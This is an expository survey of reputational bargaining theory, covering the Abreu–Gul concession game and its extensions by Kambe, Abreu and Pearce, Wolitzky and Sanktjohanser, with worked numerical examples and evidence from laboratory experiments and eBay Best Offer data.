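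Once a contest is under way, party 1 expects 1 − a₂ and party 2 expects 1 − a₁ if both are flexible. Together they expect to lose a₁ + a₂ − 1 of the surplus through delay, which is the amount by which their demands exceed it. If both demanded 0.9, each would expect to get 0.1, and together they would expect to lose 0.8.

The parties would waste the same share of the surplus if they were more patient. If both discounted at 5 percent a month instead of 5 percent a week, a flexible party would wait for a smaller chance of the other conceding, so both would concede less often and disputes would last more than four times as long. The share would also stay the same if their reputations were smaller, as long as the reputations were equal and the demands stayed at 0.6. With reputations of one in a million, a permanent deadlock would be almost impossible, but the parties would still lose 0.2 of the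 surplus because they would concede at the same rates as before.

The parties lose less of the surplus when their reputations for stubbornness differ more. In Example A, the dispute has a 90 percent chance of ending immediately. The parties lose about 0.2 in the other 10 percent of cases, so their expected payoffs add up to 0.98. If party 2's reputation were half as large as party 1's instead of a tenth, the chance of an immediate end would be only 50 percent and the payoffs would add up to 0.90. Disputes are most wasteful when the parties are about equally likely to be stubborn. An outsider who observed only the long disputes would see mostly these evenly matched pairs and the unequal pairs that happened not to settle immediately.

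Stubbornness itself lowers a party's expected payoff very little in these contests. In Example C, a commitment type expects only 0.0004 less than a flexible party. The two do equally well if the opponent concedes first, and they differ only if both sides are still holding out in week 46. A flexible party would then take its 0.4, but this is worth just 0.04 when discounted to the first week, and the opponent has only a 1 percent chance of holding out that long.

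### When disputes end

The basic model predicts a burst of agreements at the start and then a steady trickle, but many real negotiations end close to a deadline. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Fanning that produces this pattern by adding a deadline whose exact date is uncertain. As the possible dates approach, the risk that waiting will make agreement impossible grows. Each party's concession rate depends on how much its opponent loses by waiting, so both rates rise steeply. Some disputes end immediately, few end during the long middle period, many end just before the deadline, and some never end.

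A date at which the parties will learn something can have the opposite effect early in the bargaining. In another of Fanning's models, both parties know that how much delay hurts them may change at a certain time, as it might for two political parties before an election. Each makes an aggressive demand and waits, hoping that delay will turn out to hurt the other side. Both would prefer some compromises to waiting, but proposing one makes waiting more attractive to the opponent, who then still waits.

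Since delay causes most of the loss, a mediator who can tell the parties when both are flexible might help. Fanning studied a mediator who asks each side privately whether it would accept a particular deal, and announces the deal only if both agree. This can work only if the mediator sometimes stays silent even when both have agreed. Otherwise, a party that had agreed would know from the silence that the other had refused, and would think the other more likely to be stubborn. Flexible parties would then have a reason to refuse.

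In a dispute between two identical parties, the best such scheme improves on direct bargaining if the parties dislike risk or if the share that a commitment type demands is larger than the chance of meeting one. Example C easily meets the second condition, with a demand of 0.6 and a chance of 0.01. However, mediation has to leave more delay between a flexible party and one that reports being stubborn than between two flexible parties. Otherwise, flexible parties would have no reason to tell the mediator the truth.

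### Why the order of offers does not matter

The concession game leaves out new proposals, but when offers are frequent, making one amounts to conceding, as in the one-sided case. Abreu and Gul use this to prove their main theorem, that the concession game describes the outcome under almost any rules about who may make an offer and when. The parties may take turns, make offers at the same time or follow an irregular schedule, as long as each can make an offer in every short interval. As these intervals shrink, the probabilities of different divisions and dates of agreement approach those in the concession game.

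The theorem also depends on the concession game having a single equilibrium. For each set of rules, Abreu and Gul consider the probability that each party has shown itself flexible by a given date. They prove that, as offers become more frequent, any sequence of these probabilities has a subsequence that converges, and that every such limit is an equilibrium of the concession game. Because that game has only one equilibrium, all the sequences must converge to it, whatever the rules. If it had many, as an ordinary war of attrition does, different rules could lead to different equilibria.

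In Rubinstein's model, by contrast, the division depends on the ratio of the pauses between offers, however short they are. In the concession game, it depends on how much a party loses by waiting a week and how much it would gain from a concession, and neither depends on who speaks more often. This is an important advantage for the theory, since outsiders seldom know the exact order in which negotiators may speak, and there may be no fixed order.

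How frequent the offers have to be depends on how quickly agreements lose value. In Example A, they lose 5 percent with each week of delay. Suppose party 2 reveals at the start that it is flexible and then makes all the offers. Working backwards as in the one-sided case shows that party 2 would need up to five offers to reach party 1's demand of 0.6. If the offers were a week apart, party 2 could open at about 0.49 and expect a payoff of about 0.46, well above the 0.40 it would get by conceding. If they were an hour apart, it would have to open at about 0.599, and revealing flexibility would again amount to conceding. Weekly offers are therefore too infrequent in Example A, but they would be frequent enough if agreements took a year to lose 5 percent of their value.

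Relative patience still matters under the theorem, because it determines the concession rates. Who announces a demand first can also matter if each side has several possible commitment types with different demands. Abreu and Gul do not regard this as a defect, because they think being the first to take a public position might well affect how people divide a surplus. They see no reason why pausing for 10 seconds instead of 5 should affect it.

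## How much to demand, and what happens as commitment becomes rare

The concession game starts with both demands fixed, but a flexible party must first choose how much to demand. Abreu and Gul model this choice by allowing several commitment types on each side, each with its own demand. Party 1 announces a demand. Party 2 then either accepts it or announces its own, and if the two demands are incompatible, the parties play the concession game. A commitment type always announces its true demand, while a flexible party chooses a type to imitate. Imitating the greediest type is not always best, because a high demand slows the growth of a party's reputation, and the more often flexible parties make a demand, the weaker the reputation that comes with it.

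### Imitation weakens a reputation

Suppose the parties are equally patient and party 1, which has a reputation of 0.01, has demanded 0.6. Party 2 has a 5 percent chance of being committed to 0.6, a 5 percent chance of being committed to 0.8, and a 90 percent chance of being flexible.

If a flexible party 2 always demanded 0.8, party 1 would hear that demand with probability 0.95, including a probability of 0.05 that it came from a commitment type. Party 2's reputation would then be 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. As in Example B, it needs a reputation of at least 0.1 to keep up with party 1, so it would expect only 0.4. If it switched to 0.6, which only commitment types would otherwise demand, party 1 would be convinced it was stubborn, and it would expect almost 0.6. Similarly, if a flexible party 2 always demanded 0.6, it could switch to 0.8 and expect almost 0.8.

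In equilibrium, a flexible party 2 therefore has to randomize between the two demands, asking for 0.8 with probability 0.36 and for 0.6 with probability 0.64. Its reputation is about 0.13 after the higher demand and 0.08 after the lower one. Party 1 concedes immediately to a demand of 0.8 with probability 0.44, and to a demand of 0.6 with probability 0.87. Party 2 expects about 0.575 from either demand.

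For any demand a, let p be the probability that a party is committed to a, z the probability that it is committed to any demand, and m the probability that it asks for a if it is flexible. After it asks for a, its reputation is

p / (p + (1 − z)m).

This falls as m rises, and a party with a lower reputation expects less from the concession game whenever it is the stronger side. If flexible parties imitated one type too often, they would do better to imitate another. Every demand a flexible party makes must therefore bring it the same payoff, and no other demand may bring it more. Abreu and Gul prove that, with any finite number of types on each side, these conditions determine a single distribution of divisions and delays. Party 1 can sometimes mix its demands in more than one way, but the outcomes are the same.

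### The limit as commitment becomes rare

When both parties are very unlikely to be stubborn, the result no longer depends on these details. Recall that party 1's reputation grows at its concession rate λ₁, and party 2's at λ₂. If both start at z and λ₁ is larger, party 2 concedes at the start with probability

1 − z^(1 − λ₂/λ₁).

The exponent is positive, so this probability approaches 1 as z approaches zero. With smaller starting reputations the race takes longer, so the party whose reputation grows faster gains more from its advantage. The same holds if one party's starting reputation is always, say, 50 times the other's, because a fixed head start matters less as the race gets longer. "At the same rate" means that the ratio between the starting reputations stays within fixed limits as both go to zero.

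So only the concession rates matter in the limit. From the formulas for the concession game, λ₁ is larger than λ₂ if

r₂(1 − a₁) > r₁(1 − a₂).

Suppose party 1 demands a₁ = r₂/(r₁ + r₂), so that the left side is r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂). Any incompatible demand from party 2 leaves party 1 less than a₁, so 1 − a₂ < r₂/(r₁ + r₂). The right side is then smaller than r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂), and party 2 loses the race whatever it asks for. Party 1 can therefore secure r₂/(r₁ + r₂), as long as one of its commitment types makes this demand. By the same argument, party 2 can secure r₁/(r₁ + r₂). These two shares add up to the whole surplus, so neither party can get more, and no surplus is lost to delay.

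Suppose party 1 discounts at 2 percent a year and party 2 at 8 percent. Party 1's share is 0.08/(0.02 + 0.08), or 0.8, and party 2's is 0.2. If party 1 asks for 0.8 and party 2 responds by asking for 0.3, party 1's reputation grows at 16 percent a year and party 2's at 14 percent. So if both reputations start out tiny, party 2 almost certainly gives in at once.

If party 1 asked for 0.9, party 2 would win the race with any demand below 0.6. If party 2 asked for 0.59, party 1 would end up with 0.41, about half of what it could have had by asking for 0.8.

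These are the same shares as in Rubinstein's model. A small chance of stubbornness selects this outcome from the many that a war of attrition allows, but the parties' patience determines the shares. At the limit, a year's delay reduces the value of party 1's share by about 0.02 × 0.8 and party 2's by about 0.08 × 0.2. Both losses are 0.016, so neither party can use the threat of delay to get more. The relative likelihood of different stubborn demands doesn't affect the shares either. Party 1 still gets 0.8 if its commitment types are a thousand times more likely to demand 0.9 than 0.8, as long as this ratio stays fixed while all of them become rare.

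A deadline can remove the influence of patience. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, which analyzes Fanning's model of an uncertain deadline, finds that if commitment types make fixed demands, the outcome converges to the Nash bargaining solution however impatient each party is. In the example, each party would get half instead of 0.8 and 0.2. This is plausibly because, close to the deadline, the main drawback of waiting is the risk of losing the agreement altogether, and patience does not protect a party from that risk.

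### How rich the set of types must be, and how rare

If no commitment type demands exactly r₂/(r₁ + r₂), party 1 can still secure the largest available demand below it. Abreu and Gul show that if each side has a type within 0.01 of every possible share, each party's payoff in the limit is at most 0.02 below the share the formula gives it, and the parties together lose at most 0.04.

Even when there are only a few types, delay usually disappears. It can persist only if some pair of demands gives both parties exactly the same concession rate. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found such a case in 1995, with identical parties. In their case, flexible parties imitate the type with the smallest demand above one half. If this demand is 0.6, the parties still lose 0.2 of the surplus, as in Example C. Abreu and Gul consider this case exceptional because any small difference between the parties would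 break the tie.

However, breaking the tie may make little practical difference. Suppose the parties are equally patient, and one demands 0.6 and the other 0.59. As both reputations approach zero at the same rate, the probability that the party demanding 0.6 concedes immediately approaches 1, but very slowly. It is only 11 percent when both reputations are 0.01, and 29 percent when both are one in a million. It reaches 90 percent only when both are 1 in 10⁴¹.

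The example with discount rates of 2 and 8 percent converges faster, but still slowly. When party 1 asks for 0.8 and party 2 for 0.3, party 2 concedes immediately with probability 0.44 if both reputations are 0.01, and with probability 0.82 if both are one in a million. Party 1 expects 0.744 in the first case and 0.782 in the second. As the reputations shrink, party 1's payoff gets close to its limit well before the delay does, because party 1 gets 0.7 even if it gives in. The limit is therefore a better guide to how the parties divide the surplus than to how quickly they agree.

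### Becoming attached to one's own demand

Abreu and Gul assume that a stubborn party is stubborn from the start, and that everyone knows how common each type is. Kambe dropped the list of types in *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment* (1994, published 1999). In his model, both parties are flexible when they make their opening demands and may ask for anything. Then, with probability zᵢ, party i becomes attached to its demand and can no longer accept less. The other party doesn't observe whether this has happened. An opening demand reveals nothing about stubbornness, because the party making it doesn't yet know whether it will be stubborn.

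Fanning and Wolitzky state two conditions for the equilibrium. The demands must add up to exactly 1, and they must be such that a slight increase would leave the parties tied in the race to establish a reputation. A party that asks for more loses the race and has to concede, while one that asks for less simply gets less. The parties tie when ln(zᵢ)/λᵢ equals ln(zⱼ)/λⱼ. Substituting the concession rates gives

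rᵢ ln(zᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) = rⱼ ln(zⱼ)(1 − aᵢ).

Since the demands add up to 1, we can replace 1 − aⱼ with aᵢ, and 1 − aᵢ with aⱼ. The solution is

aᵢ = rⱼ ln(zⱼ) / (rᵢ ln(zᵢ) + rⱼ ln(zⱼ)).

Fanning and Wolitzky print ln(zᵢ) in the numerator instead of ln(zⱼ), which appears to be a misprint. With that numerator, the party less likely to be stubborn would get the larger share when both are equally patient, and the shares would not generally add up to 1 when their patience differs.

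Suppose the parties are equally patient, and party 1 becomes attached to its demand with probability 0.01 and party 2 with probability 0.0001. The logarithm of 0.0001 is twice that of 0.01, so party 1 gets 2/3 and party 2 gets 1/3. If party 1 asked for 0.7 instead, while party 2 still asked for 1/3, party 1 would lose the race. It would expect 2/3 if it stayed flexible, and slightly less if it became attached, because it could then never give way to a stubborn opponent.

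The parties agree immediately in this equilibrium, even if they are quite likely to become stubborn. In Abreu and Gul's model, a large chance of stubbornness brings delay, because some parties are already committed to incompatible demands. Kambe's parties choose their demands before they can become committed to them, so they can choose compatible ones.

In Kambe's formula, the division also depends on whether the two reputations go to zero at the same rate. If party 1's reputation stays 100 times as large as party 2's, its advantage gradually disappears as both shrink. With reputations of 1 in 10¹⁰ and 1 in 10¹², the shares are about 0.55 and 0.45. But if party 2's reputation is always the square of party 1's, as it is with 0.01 and 0.0001, party 1 gets 2/3 however small both become. So two parties can both be almost certainly flexible and still divide the surplus unequally for reasons other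 than patience. Predicting equal shares requires assuming that neither party's chance of stubbornness is vastly smaller than the other's.

### Threats during bargaining and more complicated types

Real negotiators can often hurt each other while they talk, as countries do with tariffs or employers and unions do in a strike. They can also take positions more complicated than a fixed demand, such as a threat to ask for more each month or a promise to reward concessions. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) allows for both. In each period, the parties choose actions that affect them immediately, and each also offers a binding contract that would govern all their later actions. Without commitment types, such a game has a vast number of equilibria.

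The solution they reach builds on a 1953 paper in which Nash let the parties choose their own disagreement point. Each party first picks a threat, an action it will take if there is no agreement, and the two threats together determine what each would get in that case. The parties then settle on the Nash bargaining solution for that disagreement point, so each chooses its threat for its effect on the settlement.

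Suppose two countries can sign a trade treaty worth 1 a year in total. While they negotiate, each gets 0.2 a year from ordinary trade. Let dᵢ be what party i gets during the talks, and r the discount rate, which Abreu and Pearce assume is the same for both. Waiting now costs party 2 only the difference between the offer and what it already gets, so party 1's concession rate becomes

λ₁ = r(1 − a₁ − d₂)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1).

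If party 1 demands 0.55 and party 2 demands 0.5, party 1's reputation grows at 5 times the discount rate and party 2's at 6 times, so party 1 loses the race. But if party 1 can impose a tariff that costs it 0.1 a year and its opponent 0.2, party 1's growth rate rises to 9 times the discount rate and party 2's to 8 times, so party 1 wins.

The tariff helps party 1 because it makes waiting hurt party 2 more than party 1. Nash's solution also divides the treaty equally without the tariff and gives party 1 a share of 0.55 with it. If party 2 could impose a similar tariff, it would, and the shares would return to one half.

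Abreu and Pearce prove that, as commitment becomes rare at the same rate on both sides, the parties' payoffs converge to Nash's solution with threats. Each party can secure almost this payoff by making one unchanging demand and carrying out one unchanging threat until the other concedes. The other party can't do better against this by taking a more elaborate position, although allowing such positions makes the proof much harder. For example, if party 2's announced position would become more generous later, party 1 might stop insisting on its original demand and propose something in between now. Party 2 might also build its reputation faster than party 1 for a time, but party 1's reputation still grows faster over the whole dispute.

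This makes fixed demands look less like an arbitrary assumption, but the theorem has conditions. Each side must have some chance of being the type that makes Nash's demand and carries out his threat. Commitment types must truthfully announce how they will behave throughout the dispute, which rules out non-transparent types. Contracts must also be binding. Without binding contracts, a party that accepts an offer cannot be sure what it will receive, and in most such games a small chance of commitment does not narrow down the outcomes.

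### What a reputation guarantees under weaker assumptions

All these results assume equilibrium. The guarantee of 13 percent for a reputation of 1 in 1,000, which does not, comes from Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*. Party 1 announces a plan of demands, and party 2 may respond to any belief under which party 1 is bound to the plan with probability at least z. If both parties discount at the same rate, the most party 1 can guarantee itself is

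1/(1 − ln(z)).

To get this share, a bargainer has to demand it at the start and then raise the demand at the discount rate until it reaches the whole surplus.

To derive the formula, let u be the opening demand, so that party 1 asks for a = u·e^(rt) at time t. The worst belief for party 1 is the one that makes party 2 hold out longest. Party 2 then thinks that party 1, unless committed, may give up the entire surplus at any moment, and that the chance of this is just high enough to make waiting worthwhile. By waiting, party 2 loses r(1 − a) per unit of time in interest on the share it could accept now, and another ra because party 1's demand is rising, for a total of r. If party 1 gives up, party 2 gains a, so it is willing to wait only if it expects party 1 to give up at a rate of at least r/a.

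Adding up this rate from the start to time T gives (1 − e^(−rT))/u. Party 1's reputation reaches 1 when this total equals −ln(z), which happens when e^(−rT) = 1 + u ln(z). Party 1's demand reaches the whole surplus when e^(−rT) = u. Party 2 will accept in time if party 1's reputation reaches 1 first, which requires 1 + u ln(z) > u, or u < 1/(1 − ln(z)).

The guarantee is smaller if party 1 can only make a constant demand, because it then loses value while it waits:

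| Party 1's reputation | Guarantee with a rising demand | Guarantee with a constant demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 7% | 2% |

For very small reputations, a rising demand guarantees about 2.7 times as much as a constant one. Equilibrium models that consider only fixed demands therefore leave out a useful tactic, though Abreu and Pearce's result suggests that the tactic makes little difference in equilibrium once commitment is rare.

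When both parties may be committed, party 1's guarantee is multiplied by 1 − z₂, because party 1 can guarantee itself nothing against an opponent bound to demand everything. Apart from that factor, the guarantee depends only on party 1's own reputation. In equilibrium, by contrast, a party gains from a larger reputation only if it is ahead of its opponent. If both reputations are 1 in 1,000, each party can guarantee itself almost 13 percent, and the theory does not determine who gets the other three quarters.

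Patience still matters a great deal. With discount rates of 2 and 8 percent and equal reputations, Wolitzky's formula for unequal patience guarantees the more patient party about 46 percent and the other about 2.5 percent. In the limit as commitment becomes rare, equilibrium gives them 80 and 20 percent. The advantage of patience therefore seems more robust than the exact shares.

### When stubborn parties choose their demands

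Commitment types in Abreu and Gul's model have no choices, but a politician who cannot retreat from a public promise can still choose what to promise. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) gives the example of Theresa May, who as British prime minister announced "red lines" for the Brexit negotiations. May probably knew better than the European negotiators how much crossing those lines would harm her.

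In Sanktjohanser's model, each party knows from the start whether it is stubborn, and both make their opening demands at the same time. A stubborn party can demand anything but can't concede afterwards. The parties are equally patient. If their demands leave part of the surplus unclaimed, they split that part equally.

In one of her examples, each party is stubborn with probability 0.1, and every party asks for either 1/3 or 4/5. Flexible parties ask for 1/3 with probability 0.38 and stubborn parties with probability 0.23. If both ask for 1/3, each gets 1/2. If one asks for 1/3 and the other for 4/5, the party asking for 4/5 concedes immediately with probability 0.72. If both ask for 4/5, they begin a long war of attrition, from which a flexible party expects only 0.2. Overall, a flexible party expects 0.371 and a stubborn one 0.362, although both could have had 1/2 if everyone had asked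 for it.

A party that tries to escape by asking for one half may fail, because nobody in this equilibrium makes that demand and the other party may draw any conclusion from it. If the other party concludes that the first is flexible, it will hold out for 4/5, and the first will have to give in. A flexible party that asked for one half would then expect only 0.34. In Abreu and Gul's model, if one commitment type always demands one half, the demand cannot prove that a party is flexible, so this equilibrium would no longer hold.

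As stubborn parties become rare, the payoff in such an equilibrium approaches

1/2 − (1/2 − a₁)²/(a₂ − 1/2),

where a₁ is the lower demand and a₂ the higher one. With demands of 1/3 and 4/5, each party expects about 0.41. With demands of 0.05 and 0.96, each expects only 0.06. Identical parties that follow the same strategy can therefore end up with almost any payoff between zero and one half. If they may follow different strategies, the surplus can be divided in any proportion without delay. Party 1 might always ask for 0.9 and party 2 for 0.1, for instance, because each expects the other to treat any different demand as a sign of flexibility. Making stubbornness rarer does not remove these equilibria.

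In other equilibria, a party's demand reveals its type. For example, if half of all parties are stubborn, stubborn parties may ask for 1/3 and flexible ones for 4/5. A stubborn party asks for less because it cannot escape a deadlock. Delay then occurs only when two flexible parties meet, so it is a sign of flexibility rather than stubbornness.

Sanktjohanser also shows that the standard prediction can return if some parties, however few, are commitment types of the original kind, which always demand one half. As the chance of meeting either kind of stubborn party goes to zero, equilibria in which both types make the same demands then converge to an equal division. But if that chance stays fixed and the stubborn parties that choose their demands are common enough relative to those that always demand one half, other outcomes remain possible. Whether there are multiple outcomes also depends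 on how extreme the parties' beliefs can be. If nobody may treat an unexpected demand as certain proof of flexibility, the only equilibrium in which identical parties behave alike and reveal nothing by their demands is the one in which everyone asks for half.

Whether patience sets the shares therefore depends on where stubbornness comes from. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, matches the assumptions to different situations. Abreu and Gul's model fits a manager who sends an employee to state a demand and gives the employee no authority to change it. Kambe's fits a company that makes an offer and then loses flexibility because it raised less money than expected. Neither model fits a political leader who knows in advance that retreat would be ruinous and chooses a demand with this in mind. For such leaders, the theory allows almost any division.

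## Laboratory and market tests of the model

The outcome of the concession game depends on each party's reputation, which researchers cannot observe in ordinary negotiations. In a laboratory, they can create reputations by mixing human players with computer players programmed to insist on a fixed demand, and telling the humans how common the computers are.

### The first experiment on the Abreu and Gul game

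Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation: An Experiment on Bargaining in the Presence of Behavioural Types*, used this method to test Abreu and Gul's model. Both players in a pair first announced a demand. If the demands were incompatible, each player then chose repeatedly between insisting on its own demand and giving in to the other's. The computer players always made the same demand and never gave in. Subjects knew how the computers played and how likely they were to meet one, but not whether their current opponent was one.

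The central prediction held. Subjects copied the computers' demand in the first stage, and costly delay often followed. But subjects made aggressive demands more often and had longer disputes than the theory predicts.

Part of the extra delay may come from the size of the demands. If both parties in Example C demanded 0.7 instead of 0.6, they would concede more slowly, and the average dispute would last about 13 weeks instead of five.

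Besides the computers, some human subjects may have been stubborn by nature. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser read the results as a sign that stubbornness is too common to treat as vanishingly rare. However, if everyone expected the extra stubbornness, it would not slow the early part of a dispute between evenly matched parties, because flexible parties would concede faster to make up for it. Stubborn subjects would slow disputes from the start only if their opponents underestimated how many of them there were.

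Embrey and colleagues also found evidence of what they call complementary types, players whose opening demand accommodates the computers' demand. If the computers insist on 0.7, for example, a complementary type opens by asking for 0.3.

This is hard to explain as the choice of a flexible party. Sanktjohanser points out that such a party never benefits from making a demand it knows to be compatible with its opponent's, since it can always concede later. If it asked for more and gave in at once, it would still get 0.3 from a computer and might get more from a human, a chance that a complementary type gives up.

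Complementary types also make imitation more profitable. Suppose a player who demands 0.7 expects to get 0.3 from most opponents, because they are as likely to be stubborn as the player is. If one opponent in five opens by asking for 0.3, the player immediately gets 0.7 from that opponent, which raises the player's expected share to 0.38. Some of the aggressive demands in the experiment may therefore have been a sensible response to accommodating opponents.

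### Imitation when subjects know what stubbornness looks like

In a second experiment, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (*The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, 2022) let players take turns making offers, so they could revise their demands. The surplus shrank by 10 percent after each round. Two flexible players who knew each other's type would agree to give the first proposer about 0.53 of the surplus. In some sessions, each subject had a 25 percent chance of facing a computer player that insisted on 0.7.

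In half of the main treatments, either player could also take an outside option, which gave each of them one third of the surplus. That is more than the 0.3 that a demand of 0.7 leaves, so a flexible player who hears that demand should walk out, and an imitator would end up with only a third. The theory therefore predicts imitation only when there is no outside option.

The opening demands of human players, after three practice games, were as follows:

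| Computer players | Outside option | Subjects | Demanded more than 2/3 | Demanded between 1/2 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 96 | about 45% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 96 | 13% | 42% |
| No | No | 40 | 11% | 54% |
| No | Yes | 40 | 10% | 56% |

With computers present and no outside option, almost all the demands above two thirds were for exactly 0.7. Subjects seldom demanded 0.7 when the outside option made it unprofitable, which is good evidence that they imitated the computers for strategic reasons. Mere exposure to the number is unlikely to explain the difference, because the computers also demanded 0.7 in the treatment with the outside option, and every treatment had an on-screen button for demanding it.

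Imitation also made the demand less convincing, as the theory predicts. If only 13 percent of humans had asked for 0.7, a subject who heard that demand would have had about a 72 percent chance of facing a computer. Because 45 percent asked for it, the chance was only about 43 percent.

The sessions without computers support the theory less. About one subject in ten still demanded more than two thirds, and kept doing so in later games even though opponents usually rejected these demands. Heggedal and colleagues therefore estimate that 10 to 13 percent of their subjects were obstinate. If the other subjects had expected this, some should have imitated the obstinate ones when there was no outside option. But demands above two thirds were about as common without the option as with it.

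Heggedal and colleagues suggest that, without the computers to supply one, subjects had no shared idea of what a stubborn opponent would demand. Most asked for something close to an even split. The sessions without computers had only 40 subjects per treatment, so a little imitation could have gone undetected, but not a rate near the 33 to 36 percent observed when computers were present. This suggests that the model applies outside the laboratory only if stubborn people exist and the parties roughly agree on how common they are and what they insist on.

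It is also uncertain how many of the obstinate subjects were commitment types in the strict sense. In games with neither computer players nor an outside option, some subjects opened by demanding more than two thirds. Of those whose game reached the third round, only half demanded that much again. The rest may have opened with a greedy offer they did not mean to stand by.

A concern for fairness can also look like commitment. Suppose a subject refuses 46 out of 100 and then asks for half of the remaining 90, which is only 45. Earlier experiments often recorded such self-defeating counter-offers, and Embrey and colleagues noted that a player committed to half would be expected to make them. But such a player would never take an outside option worth a third, and some subjects did so when they received an unequal offer. Heggedal and colleagues conclude that these subjects disliked being treated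 unequally. When humans bargained with each other, the player who received the first offer walked out immediately in 16 to 18 percent of games. As a result, the outside option reduced delay but did not increase the players' total earnings.

Players' gender also seems to affect how often they imitate stubborn types. In *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, Malik, Mihm and colleagues ran another experiment based on Abreu and Gul's game. They found that men imitated these types more often than women did when players did not know each other's gender. The difference disappeared when players did know. Abreu and Gul's equilibrium does not account for such an effect.

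### Bargaining on eBay

Laboratory subjects play for small sums under rules they have just learned. The online marketplace eBay offers very different evidence. Under its Best Offer feature, a seller posts a price, and a buyer can pay it or propose a lower one. Each side then has 48 hours to accept, reject or make a counter-offer, and each can make up to three offers. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 25 million listings that led to such exchanges.

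They report that one third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement. In a summary in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, team members Backus and Tadelis (2020) report that about 17 percent ended with the seller accepting the buyer's first offer. By either figure, most negotiations ended in a delayed agreement or no agreement.

Some agreements were immediate and others slower, which fits the theory. Patience also seems to help, since buyers who chose slower shipping, and so may have been more patient, paid less.

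eBay users' concessions fit the model much less well. When one side makes a large concession, the other tends to do the same, and their offers converge gradually. Users are also especially likely to propose the midpoint between the last two offers, and this works. A buyer who offers 55 percent of the seller's most recent price is less likely to succeed than one who offers 50 percent, even though 55 percent is more generous.

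In Abreu and Gul's model, proposing the midpoint amounts to conceding, but on eBay the other side often accepts that offer. Backus and colleagues suspect that this reflects social norms that existing theories leave out. According to Wolitzky's 2024 lecture, studies of union contracts found something similar: strikes are more frequent and longer when uncertainty is greater, as theory predicts, but it is rare for one side to concede completely.

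Negotiations also break down too often to fit models in which stubbornness is rare. In the concession game, permanent deadlock requires both sides to be commitment types. If 10 to 13 percent of people on each side were obstinate, as Heggedal and colleagues estimate, fewer than 2 percent of negotiations would fail. But Freyberger and Larsen, in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, estimate that when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, 43 percent of negotiations for the median product on eBay still end without a deal. For the concession game to produce that many failures, about two thirds of buyers and two thirds of sellers would have to be commitment types.

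Sanktjohanser cites the frequent delayed breakdowns as a reason to study models in which stubbornness is common. In her model, a large share of stubborn parties can lead either to immediate agreement or to long delays, depending on which demands the parties expect. Her model could fit the eBay pattern, but that does not show that her explanation is right. Negotiations on eBay can also fail because a party runs out of offers or finds a better deal elsewhere, and the concession game includes neither possibility.

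### Why market data cannot reveal commitment types

Freyberger and Larsen analyze eBay bargaining without commitment types. They assume each party knows what the item is worth to itself but not to the other. Suppose a seller would accept $60 for a camera but thinks the buyer may be willing to pay $90. The seller may turn down $70, hoping for more, and the buyer may leave. The refusal would look the same in the data if the seller could not accept less than $90, or were imitating a seller who could not.

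More data of the same kind would not settle this, because a list of offers does not record what the parties believe about each other. Asking the parties would not help much either. Heggedal and colleagues point out that whether a party is stubborn is private information with strategic value, so a flexible seller has good reason not to admit being flexible.

Sellers who negotiate many times provide somewhat better evidence. In *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining*, Send and Serena (2022) used the eBay data to look for sellers who refuse to lower their price. They call a seller insistent if, for example, the seller lists an item at $90, receives an offer of $70 and asks for $90 again. Sellers did this at their first opportunity in 1.3 percent of the 6.7 million negotiations analyzed. That figure is a poor estimate of how common stubborn sellers are, because the sample leaves out sellers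 who declined an offer without naming a price, and they may be just as stubborn.

The best predictor of insistence was whether the same seller had insisted with earlier buyers. It had more than four times the predictive power of the next best predictor, the size of the buyer's offer. This supports Abreu and Gul's assumption that stubbornness is partly a lasting trait.

But other findings point to different causes. A commitment type would repeat its price in response to any lower offer, whereas these sellers were most likely to insist when the offer was very low or close to the asking price. Send and Serena suggest that very low offers may offend sellers, and that sellers take high ones as a sign that the buyer can be pushed to pay more. The second reaction resembles what the reputational model predicts once a party has shown that it is flexible.

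Sellers also insisted more when they were negotiating with several buyers over the same item, or when they had listed it below the usual price. Sellers with several buyers could easily wait for someone else, and those with low list prices had little left to concede. Both could have insisted for these reasons without being irrational or pretending to be.

Sellers with less than the median experience insisted in 1.9 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.75 percent for the others. One might expect the opposite if sellers learned to profit from imitating stubborn types. Experienced sellers conceded less overall, but they tended to make small concessions rather than none. Abreu and Gul's model does not allow small concessions, but they seem to be the better tactic on eBay.

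Insistent sellers also reached agreement less often, in 9.6 percent of negotiations compared with 32.3 percent for other sellers. Agreement was less likely even compared with sellers who made only small concessions, and when the parties did agree, Send and Serena found no significant difference in the price. These comparisons do not establish that insisting was a mistake, because a seller who loses one buyer may later sell to another at the full price.

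## When a reputation for stubbornness does not pay

An eBay buyer who meets a stubborn seller can buy from someone else, but a party to the concession game cannot switch to another opponent. Once it is certain that its opponent will never concede, it accepts whatever the opponent's demand leaves. Flexible parties imitate commitment types because they expect this surrender. If the opponent has a better option than surrendering, or if holding out no longer looks like stubbornness, imitation can gain nothing or even leave the imitator worse off.

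### When leaving is better than giving in

In *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, Compte and Jehiel (2002) let each party end the negotiation by taking an outside option. They assume this option is worth more than accepting a commitment type's demand, but less than the party's share under Rubinstein's formula. Suppose two equally patient parties each have a 1 percent chance of being committed to demanding 0.7 of the surplus, and both get 0.35 if either leaves. That is more than the 0.3 a party would get by giving in to the demand, but less than the 0.5 each would get if both were known to be flexible.

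A threat to leave for 0.35 would not be credible between two parties known to be flexible, but a flexible party that hears a demand of 0.7 does leave. An imitator therefore gets 0.35, when it could have had 0.5 by asking for an even split. Since flexible parties don't imitate, anyone who demands 0.7 is a commitment type, so the other party is right to leave. Compte and Jehiel prove that this is the only equilibrium. In it, each flexible party shows that it is flexible as soon as it can, and two flexible parties agree at once on Rubinstein's shares.

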